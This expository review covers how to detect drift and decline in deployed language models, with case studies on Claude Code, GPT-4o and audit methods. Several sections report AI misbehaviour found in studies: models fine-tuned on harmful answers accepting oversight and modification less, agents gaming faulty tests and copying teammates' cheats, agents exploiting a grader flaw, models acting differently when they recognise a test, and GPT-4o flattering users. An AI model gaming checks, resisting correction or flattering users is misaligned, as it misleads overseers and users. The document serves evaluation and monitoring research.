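Every training set contained 6,000 medical questions. Some share of the answers, called the dose, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. Drift was the difference between a model trained on a given dose and one trained on correct answers only. Comparing with the original model would have mixed the effect of the harmful answers with the effect of the training itself, because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

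The battery had three parts. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or influence its task doesn't need. Another thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty questions came in six wordings. The third part was 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate AI model labelled each reply as aligned or not, and the score was the percentage labelled aligned.

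To measure the error, Kaplan had every version of each model answer the whole battery twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions and settings tested, the number expected by chance.

When the AI judge rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it caused only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge. A judge's constant biases also largely cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the judge changes too. However, no comparison can reveal a change that the judge cannot recognise.

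Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the battery would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which is also used to calculate the sample size of a randomised test.

| Part of the battery | Smallest detectable drift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning on | about 3 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning off, or Llama | 6.5 to 11 |
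| Harmful requests, either model | 11 to 23 |

Precision was best for Qwen with reasoning on because about 95% of its answers were aligned, so they varied little. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Adding more wordings of each question helps less, because a model tends to answer them all alike. The need for so many questions makes many published results hard to interpret. By Kaplan's calculation, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, while one well-known evaluation has only eight questions.

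The unmodified Qwen's scores also differed by up to 3 points between server instances, about as much as the smallest drift the battery could detect. An operator who tested the old version on one machine and the new version on another could mistake the effect of hardware or server setup for drift.

### Why one overall score missed the change

In a preliminary run, the battery covered seven dispositions with 47 questions. Training Qwen on entirely harmful advice changed the overall score by only −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), so a report of that number alone would have shown no clear change. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second drop was borderline.

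Averaging had diluted the change. If two of seven equally weighted scores fall by 18 and 16 points and the others don't change, the average falls by about 5 points. Judging by the width of the interval, this run could reliably detect only overall shifts of about 7.5 points or more. But scoring each disposition separately raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does with subgroup charts. The largest changes in a first run also tend to be partly luck, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the two dispositions that had moved. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18.

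### How reasoning hid the drift

The next table shows the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, at each dose.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

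With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training until harmful examples made up nearly all the data. But when they made up 75% of the data, the same weights gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

Measurements inside the model agreed with the results obtained with reasoning turned off. Kaplan tracked how far the model's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. At a dose of 75%, it had moved 71% of the way to the fully harmful version. This measure is sensitive but not specific, since training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward did, without making the model's answers less aligned.

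A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. Even 256 tokens of repeated dots seemed to hide some of it, though less reliably. The training examples contained no reasoning, so training may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Reasoning pushes every version close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but this can't account for 30 points. The written reasoning was about as aligned as the answers, so there was little sign of a model planning harm and then hiding it.

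Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. This would cut the 75% model's self-interest score from about 95% to about 57%, while the original model's score would fall only from 96% to 83%. Someone monitoring the battery scores would see a sudden drop on the day the setting changed and might blame the setting alone, but the extra drop comes from training that may have happened months earlier.

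Kaplan varied both the model and its inputs, so the study can separate their effects. In one test, the unmodified Qwen first received 100 medical exchanges with harmful answers, written as if it had given them itself. Its self-interest score differed by less than one point from its score after correct examples, and it gave no harmful medical advice. It left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. This suggests that a model's dispositions can persist despite bad inputs, but the reported test was run with reasoning on, a setting that had also hidden the effects of training.

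The instrument is a good example of how to run a test battery, but the evidence for it comes from two small models and deliberate fine-tuning. Nobody has yet tested it on a provider's ordinary updates.

### Measuring a conversation as a loop

In 2024, before these instruments existed, Pan, Jones and colleagues described "in-context reward hacking", in which a model with fixed weights pursues a goal over repeated rounds of feedback and causes side effects. In one of their examples, an agent that rewrote its posts to attract more engagement also made them more toxic. They warned that tests on fixed datasets miss such effects. The models they used are now far out of date, but later experiments have confirmed that repeated exposure to earlier outputs can change how a model behaves.

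In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) try to measure the loop itself, which they treat as a chain of prompt, response and next prompt. They propose two measures. One of them, "closure", checks whether each stage receives the message that the previous stage sent. A memory tool that drops a customer's instruction would break closure, even if no component reported an error.

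The other measure, "contribution", is how much a message helps to determine what comes next. Let S be the message a participant receives, A its reply and S′ the message that comes back. H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Then

ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

If knowing S leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about S′, and knowing A as well reduces this to 1.5 bits, then ε is 0.25. A value near zero would mean the reply made almost no difference to what followed.

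The study applied the measures to 58 conversations between a person and a model, eight between models, and 2,171 between people playing a game. Replacing each reply with one from another turn reduced the contribution by 87% to 92%, so the measure responds to whether the messages belong together. But it gave a clear reading for the model's side in only 25 of the 58 conversations. All 58 came from one person, so it is hard to say what would be normal for anyone else.

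Closure remained untested because the logs stored each message only once, so the message sent and the message received were always identical in the data. The numerical summary of closure can also miss differences between the two sets of messages, because it compares only their entropy, and different messages can have the same entropy.

Neither measure distinguishes a change in the model from a change in its inputs. Contribution could fall because the model began ignoring its prompts or the user changed the subject more often. Hafez and colleagues say that they have no validated detector, and they report no false-alarm rate or detection delay.

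People use the word "drift" loosely. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), for example, presents a commercial drift detector for coding agents that compares each user's prompt with example sentences describing good and bad working habits. On held-out prompts from real sessions, it reached an AUC of 0.83 against an AI judge's labels. But the detector scores what the user wrote rather than what the agent did, so its scores would stay the same if the provider replaced the model and users kept sending the same prompts. The tool also adds its alert to the agent's instructions, which makes it part of the feedback loop it is monitoring.

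### How cheating spread among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026; not the Vaid of the hospital simulations) gives much stronger evidence that inputs alone can change an agent's behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for only that input.

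The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model once per round. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, which showed whether the automatic tests had accepted each submission. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

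Teammates working on the same problem might cheat one after another because the problem is easy to cheat on, rather than because the first cheat influenced the next. Vaid therefore also planted records and changed one feature at a time. With no cheat in the record, 44% of Luna agents, 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated. With one accepted cheat in it, the rates were 96%, 58% and 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

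Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. The difference seems to come largely from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents given an empty team record without it cheated in 4 of 68. A small edit to a prompt can change behaviour a lot before any loop begins.

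These experiments separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed model, because the weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. A battery of tests given to one agent at a time would show the same low cheating rate before and after the cheat entered the record. The added cheat is a change in the deployed system if the record is the team's own memory, and performative drift if the record is a customer's repository.

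Rejecting cheats did not fully stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code still cheated. They may have taken the earlier cheat as permission, as a demonstration of how to pass, or both. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

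The effect carried over to new tasks, but mostly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This suggests testing a deployed agent by restarting it without its history and giving it the same task. If its behaviour recovers, the accumulated context is more likely to be the cause than the weights.

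Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may be due to warnings posted in some networks, which kept the share there at 12% after three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread of cheating therefore depended heavily on the task, and every task in the study was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

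The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents correctly solved 37 in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the grader marked the other 34 problems as solved. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the library contributed. But an operator who watched only the number of solved problems would have seen rapid improvement.

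### Tests that models recognise

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and then behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did make one, and whether the model then did better or worse depended on whether that information was correct.

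A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also have hinted at the test's purpose, which would make this result easier to reconcile with the earlier one.

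Test awareness distorts comparisons between versions unless both versions react to the test in the same way. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted differently, since the upgrade cut cheating by 23 points without the extra line and by 46 points with it. A battery that looks like a test could therefore overstate how much an upgrade reduces cheating in ordinary use.

Prompts from real use are harder for a model to recognise as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which developers take de-identified conversations from a recent deployment, keep the opening part fixed, and have a new model continue from there. OpenAI has also applied it to agents that use tools. Since the recorded inputs stay the same, any difference between two models' continuations comes from the models or from chance. The inputs are also more realistic than invented test prompts because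 they include the earlier system's effects on the conversation. But as with a shadow audit, developers can't learn from the log how users would have replied to the new model.

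## Deployed language-model products: cases of real and suspected decline

A company whose product seems to be getting worse has to infer the cause from complaints, logs and test scores, unlike researchers who fine-tune a model on harmful answers and know what they changed. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code, and published a detailed account.

### Three changes to Claude Code

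Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the program sometimes appeared to freeze, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again on April 7.

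The second change, on March 26, introduced a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so on later turns it has a record of why it made each edit. To reduce the computation needed to resume old sessions, Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once when a session had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why other users reached their usage limits too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

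On April 16, Anthropic tried to curb the wordiness of a new model, Opus 4.7, by adding an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. A later evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

All three were changes to the system. Only discarding the reasoning affected later turns through feedback, because the model's reasoning on one turn is part of its input on the next. The effort setting and the brevity instruction applied to each turn regardless of earlier ones.

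| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Lower default effort | Users who kept the default |
| March 26–April 6 | Lower default effort, discarded reasoning | The same users, and anyone who resumed a session after an hour |
| April 7–9 | Discarded reasoning | Only users with resumed sessions |
| April 10–15 | None | Perhaps users who had not updated the program |
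| April 16–19 | Brevity instruction | Claude Code users on any of three models |

### Why the decline looked vague and the tests missed it

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how symptoms varied with the date and the features people used. In late March, for example, two users might have had different problems, or one of them might have had none. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

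Averages also hide changes of this kind. Suppose one session in ten sits idle for an hour, and the bug cuts the success rate of those sessions from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 78%. Detecting that fall with 80% power takes about 6,500 sessions before the change and another 6,500 after. An operator who looks only at the sessions that sat idle needs about 80 before and 80 after. But an operator would split the data this way only if they suspected idle time, and could do so only if the logs recorded the pauses.

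Anthropic's checks missed the bug for several reasons. It appeared only in stale sessions, which a fixed test battery that starts every task in a new session would never produce. Many staff used a version for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

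The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow. Anthropic found the drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. It doesn't report how many tasks were in the evaluation that showed the drop, or whether 3% means percentage points. An operator would need about 2,900 independent tasks per version to reliably detect a drop from 80% to 77%, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

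Test conditions can also shift scores on this scale. In another engineering post, Anthropic found that giving its test machines five times as much memory raised scores on SWE-bench, a standard set of coding tasks, by 1.54 percentage points. The 3% drop also came from only one of several evaluations, so it could partly be luck, though this is less likely because two models showed it. Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to remove the line, because doing so had little downside.

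Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every prompt change on each model separately, and keep removing prompt lines one at a time to see what each does. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that could make the model less capable. The rollout may help most with diagnosis, because it works like a randomised test if Anthropic chooses the first users at random.

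### An audit of one user's logs

In early April, before Anthropic published its account, a complaint on GitHub reported an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the GitHub account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same figures and explains that Claude produced the analysis from the user's logs. The logs run from January 30 to April 1 and contain 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file.

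| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30–February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13–March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8–23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These figures are good evidence that the agent worked differently for this user in March than in early February, but much weaker evidence about why. The audit linked the decline to Anthropic hiding the model's reasoning from users, a change it rolled out between March 5 and 12. In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the audit, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that this had changed only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to an earlier change on February 9, when Opus 4.6 began setting the length of its own reasoning.

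The February change fits the timing better than any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the default effort changed. The audit also estimated that the model's reasoning was 67% shorter by late February. But reads per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the first week of the record to 6.3 in the second, before either change, so the measure can change a lot for other reasons, such as a new kind of task. The good period is also a small baseline, with about 1,200 edits by the audit's percentages, compared with about 14,900 in the last period.

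The user's workload grew at the same time. The user ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The audit reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model and attributes much of it to wasted work. But it counts 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests for February. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so it is likely that the February record is incomplete and the true rise was smaller.

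The user had also written a script to catch phrases the model used when trying to stop early or avoid blame. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. The user had added each phrase in response to an incident, so the script was bound to find more matches in the period when those incidents occurred. Like the Nautilus Compass detector, it fed its corrections back to the agent it was monitoring.

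One reader in the thread suggested that the agents' own code was the problem. The agents had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend during the good period, and later sessions had to work with that code. This would be performative drift, and the audit's figures can't rule it out. Running the same tasks in old and new copies of the repository would have tested the idea.

### Faults in the servers, 2025

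Anthropic had investigated a similar wave of complaints in August and September 2025 and also found three overlapping causes, but those were in the servers that run the models. According to InfoQ (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, at its worst on August 31, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration corrupted the output of three models for several days. A fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks.

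The routing error tended to hit the same people repeatedly, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Some users would have seen a run of bad answers while others saw none. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added another model to those affected as late as September 12. Many users suspected that Anthropic was weakening its models to save money. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

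The 2025 faults were also system changes with no feedback path. A fixed set of tests sent through the API could have caught them if it had covered every type of server, but it would have missed the 2026 faults because those were in Claude Code. To test the whole deployed system, an operator has to run the tests through the same interfaces that users use.

### When users' ratings train the next model

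OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, involved a feedback path. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Answers from earlier versions therefore influenced the next version through users' ratings.

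OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.7 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal 1 − w, the candid answer gets 0.7 in total and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3w. Once w exceeds one third, training rewards the flattering answer more, even though the candid one still scores higher on the main signal.

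OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and completed the rollout on April 25. Based on what it saw after the release, it changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

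The live comparison could not have settled the matter, however well OpenAI had randomised it, because it judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to train the update. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model wins such a comparison, and a larger sample only makes that result more certain. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a forum copy of OpenAI's first explanation, adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief comparison also relies on short-term feedback and does not fully account for such changes.

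In this case the feedback loop changed the system, and a measurement with the same bias hid the change. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI initially thought each change may have contributed. It did not report a test that removed the changes one at a time, as Anthropic later did with parts of its prompt. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when live comparisons look good.

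### Audits that expire

A company that rents a model usually can't investigate changes like these, yet it may rely on one test of the model for a long time. In New York City, a bias audit of hiring software can serve as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* examines whether such results last. Its author, Mika Facchini, had models decide how much to invest in a start-up, keeping the pitch the same but varying the founder's name and university. Each model answered 5,400 prompts in September 2025, and Facchini repeated the test in September and October 2026.

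Of the four original models, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders. In 2026, with identical prompts, the difference was 0.37. A joint test of nine such effects, including those for gender and origin, showed that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But none of the nine changes was significant by itself in the stricter analysis, which treated all the answers about one founder name as related.

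Five weeks after the 2026 test, the elite-university effect in GPT-4.1 was almost the same, at 0.38, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation. But in another model, Claude Fable 5.1, the effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, under the same model name. One repeat per model is too few to establish how much these scores normally vary. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced the model, and the 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually answered.

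When a provider replaces a model, an audit of the old one can lead auditors to track the wrong measure. With DeepSeek's earlier model, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those who got it received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor a year later, the gap in funding rates was 33 points. The gap in amounts had shrunk to about €9,400, so an auditor who tracked only amounts would have reported less bias.

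On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so a September audit of gemini-3.7-flash no longer describes the model that customers get under that name. Google disclosed the change in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have known. Facchini found no contract that promised a stable model. Stated notice periods for retiring standard models ran up to six months. In the two cases where notice could be compared with policy, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months, although their own policies stated six.

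Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a change, and recording which model version produced each response. This should work when a provider replaces a model on a known date. It would not have caught Anthropic's 2025 faults, which were unintended and therefore unannounced, so customers also need to run tests on a regular schedule.

### What practitioners report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) collects the difficulties that people who monitor AI describe. The report comes from a centre within the US standards agency NIST and draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It puts total workshop attendance at over 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are only nearly verbatim.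 Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme.

Participants asked how to detect when a model has become stale and whether anyone had established a performance baseline to compare it with. One asked how monitoring for drift should change when operators act more quickly on what they find, which is another instance of the closed-loop problem.

Participants also had trouble with logs scattered across many machines and services. This could make a bug like the one in Claude Code hard to find, because it arose from the interaction of the program's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning. Engineers who saw the logs of only one of these components might have found nothing unusual.

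Rao and colleagues list the feedback loop between people and AI as under-researched, and one participant said that practitioners were not thinking about it enough. Another asked how to document changes in users' behaviour caused by using these systems. Rao and colleagues don't say how many participants held each view, and they test no monitoring method. Their report is useful as a list of problems that practitioners recognise, although the participants described these problems before most of the events in this section.

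### How much user complaints prove

Users can notice a decline before a developer's tests detect it. Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent soon after the default effort changed, but Anthropic's evaluations and staff initially failed to reproduce the problems. Anthropic says that feedback sent through the program and reproducible examples posted online enabled it to find the causes. A technology executive quoted by LeadDev noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

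Complaints are a poor guide to when a fault begins and ends. On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers had seen a significant recent decline, and linked it to Anthropic's lowering of the default effort. Anthropic had reversed that change a week earlier, and none of its three changes was in force when the article appeared.

People who complain also differ from those who don't. A participant in the NIST workshops said users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Other grievances can add to complaints. Fortune (2026) reported on April 24 that Anthropic had been changing its prices during the same period, which could have made customers less forgiving. In the Hacker News thread, several heavy users said they had noticed no decline. Some credited their habit of splitting work into small steps, which may have protected them from problems that affected long sessions.

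Users' expectations also change. After a good month, the audit's author gave the agents far more work to do at once. If users respond to good results by setting harder tasks, success rates can fall while the system stays the same, which is another form of performative drift. Most users could compare the product only with their memory of it because, according to the audit's author, Claude Code deletes session logs after 20 days by default. Another user in the thread counted twice as many expletives per message as in the previous three weeks, and wrote that either the model or their own patience had degraded.

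The published cases probably make complaints look more reliable than they are, because companies write postmortems when they find a fault and seldom when they investigate and find nothing. Nobody knows how often a wave of complaints is a false alarm. The GPT-4o case also shows that users can like a change that makes a product worse.

A complaint is much more useful when it identifies a particular session. In April 2026, a Claude Code user sent Anthropic the identifiers of five conversations. Cherny replied on Hacker News that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The turns in which the model had invented facts contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to think and suggested turning it off. The user did so but still got poor results, and concluded that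 this was not the solution. Anthropic's account of the three changes, published later that month, does not mention the feature.

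## Building a benchmark index for a deployed agent, with a worked example

The companies and users in these cases looked for causes only after a decline, using whatever records they had. An operator can prepare for a decline by running a reference system under the same conditions as the live agent and dividing one success rate by the other. This ratio is based on the idea behind the Harris index, which compares a factory controller's performance with the best achievable under the same disturbances. The version for AI agents is built from the available evidence and is not an established standard.

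### What carries over from control engineering

The ratio still applies to a coding agent, but the operator can't calculate the reference as Harris did, because the agent's passes and failures don't follow the equations of a linear loop. The operator has to measure the reference by running a second system, which requires new definitions of the response delay, the achievable floor and the shared disturbance.

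For an agent, the delay that matters most is the time until the operator knows whether a task succeeded. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests (proposed code changes) in public GitHub repositories. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 57.7% were accepted within six minutes, but those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, and some requests were still open when the data ended. An operator should therefore score every task at the same age, such as two weeks. Otherwise, quick decisions will be overrepresented in the latest month's scores.

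Nobody knows the highest success rate an agent could reach on real tasks, so the index uses a frozen earlier version of the agent as its reference instead of the minimum variance floor. A ratio of 1 means the agent is as good as that earlier version, not that it is as good as possible. An operator who wants to know how much room for improvement remains can add the strongest available system as another reference.

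To expose the live and frozen systems to the same disturbances, an operator can assign tasks to them at random during the same weeks.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) provides evidence that frozen references can remove a shared disturbance. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Their checks suggest that the rise came mainly from stricter voters, not from harder prompts or changes in the website. When they estimated each month's shift from other unchanged models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

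### A fall from 80% to 72%

Suppose a firm launches a coding agent in March and 80% of its tasks succeed, meaning that the code change passes review and nobody reverts it within two weeks. In June the rate is 72%. The firm has kept the whole March system unchanged and gives it a random share of June's tasks, of which 76% succeed. It also tries the March system on June tasks from comparable projects that have never been exposed to the agent, and 79% of those succeed.

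| What differs between the two rates | Rates | Fall in points | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date: March system in March, then in June on unexposed projects | 80% and 79% | 1 | Intrinsic drift |
| The agent's earlier work: March system in June, on unexposed and then on customers' projects | 79% and 76% | 3 | Performative drift |
| The version: March system, then June system, on customers' projects in June | 76% and 72% | 4 | System change |

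The index is 72/76 = 0.95. A historical benchmark would be 72/80 = 0.90, which counts the harder environment against the agent.

To recover the four points, the firm can return to the March version or undo its updates one at a time until it finds the harmful one. Neither would recover the three points lost to accumulated code. For those, the firm would have to repair the repositories.

With 1,000 tasks per group, the standard error of each difference is about two points. The next table treats all tasks as independent.

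| Part | Estimate | 95% interval | Tasks per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| System change | 4 | 0.2 to 7.8 | about 1,900 |
| Performative drift | 3 | −0.7 to 6.7 | about 3,000 |
| Intrinsic drift | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | about 25,600 |

Of the separate changes, only the system change is distinguishable from zero, and only barely, since the interval for the index runs from 0.90 to just under 1. The March system's total fall from 80% to 76% is also distinguishable from zero, so the firm knows that the environment became harder, but not whether its agent made it harder.

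The firm could reduce the error by giving both versions copies of the same tasks. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them takes about half as many tasks.

### The same grader can judge two versions differently

Using the same AI judge to decide which tasks succeeded doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between two versions of an agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts with test results for 20 pairs of coding-agent versions. In 32 of the 60 judge-pair combinations, the judge's errors differed enough between versions to detectably bias the comparison. Judges were also more likely to accept failed changes from more capable agents.

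Suppose the judge in the example accepts 95% of successful changes and 15% of failed ones. A true success rate p then becomes a judged rate of

0.15 + 0.80p

If this holds for both versions, rates of 76% and 72% become judged rates of 75.8% and 72.6%. The gap shrinks to 3.2 points, but the same version still scores higher. If the June version's failures look more convincing and the judge accepts 30% of them, its judged rate is 76.8% and it appears to be the better version.

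Correcting the June score with error rates measured in March would give 77.3%, which is even further from the true 72%. In Jiapeng Li's data, reusing an old version's error rates raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. It is better to use people or thorough tests to check a random sample of current work from both versions.

Judges can also change over time. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) detects this with anchors, a fixed set of human-graded outputs that the judge repeatedly regrades. The product can't affect these outputs, so a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. The method correctly identified a real replacement of the judge's model in all 60 runs. However, if the alarms for the product and the judge sound close together, the method attributes both to the judge, which could hide a real decline in the product. Anchors also can't reveal errors that the judge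 makes only on a new version's work.

The firm's one-point estimate of intrinsic drift is especially sensitive to shifts in grading standards, because it compares a March score with a June score. If reviewers have become stricter, as voters did on Chatbot Arena, the firm would mistake stricter grading for a harder environment. It can check by having June's reviewers grade stored March changes without telling them the date. If 79% of those changes now pass, the shift in grading accounts for the entire one-point estimate.

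### Missing outcomes and repeat users

Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, treat biased raters and missing outcomes as parts of one measurement problem. (They use "closed loop" for an evaluation whose findings lead to changes in the agent or in the evaluation itself.) They model the score that rater e gives to case x as

yₑ(x) = gₑ(θ(x)) + bₑ(x) + εₑ

Here θ is the agent's real performance, gₑ converts it to the rater's scale, bₑ is the rater's bias and εₑ is noise. With a single rater, an operator can't separate bias from performance. Some scores are also missing, and not at random, because users whose tasks fail silently tend to leave first.

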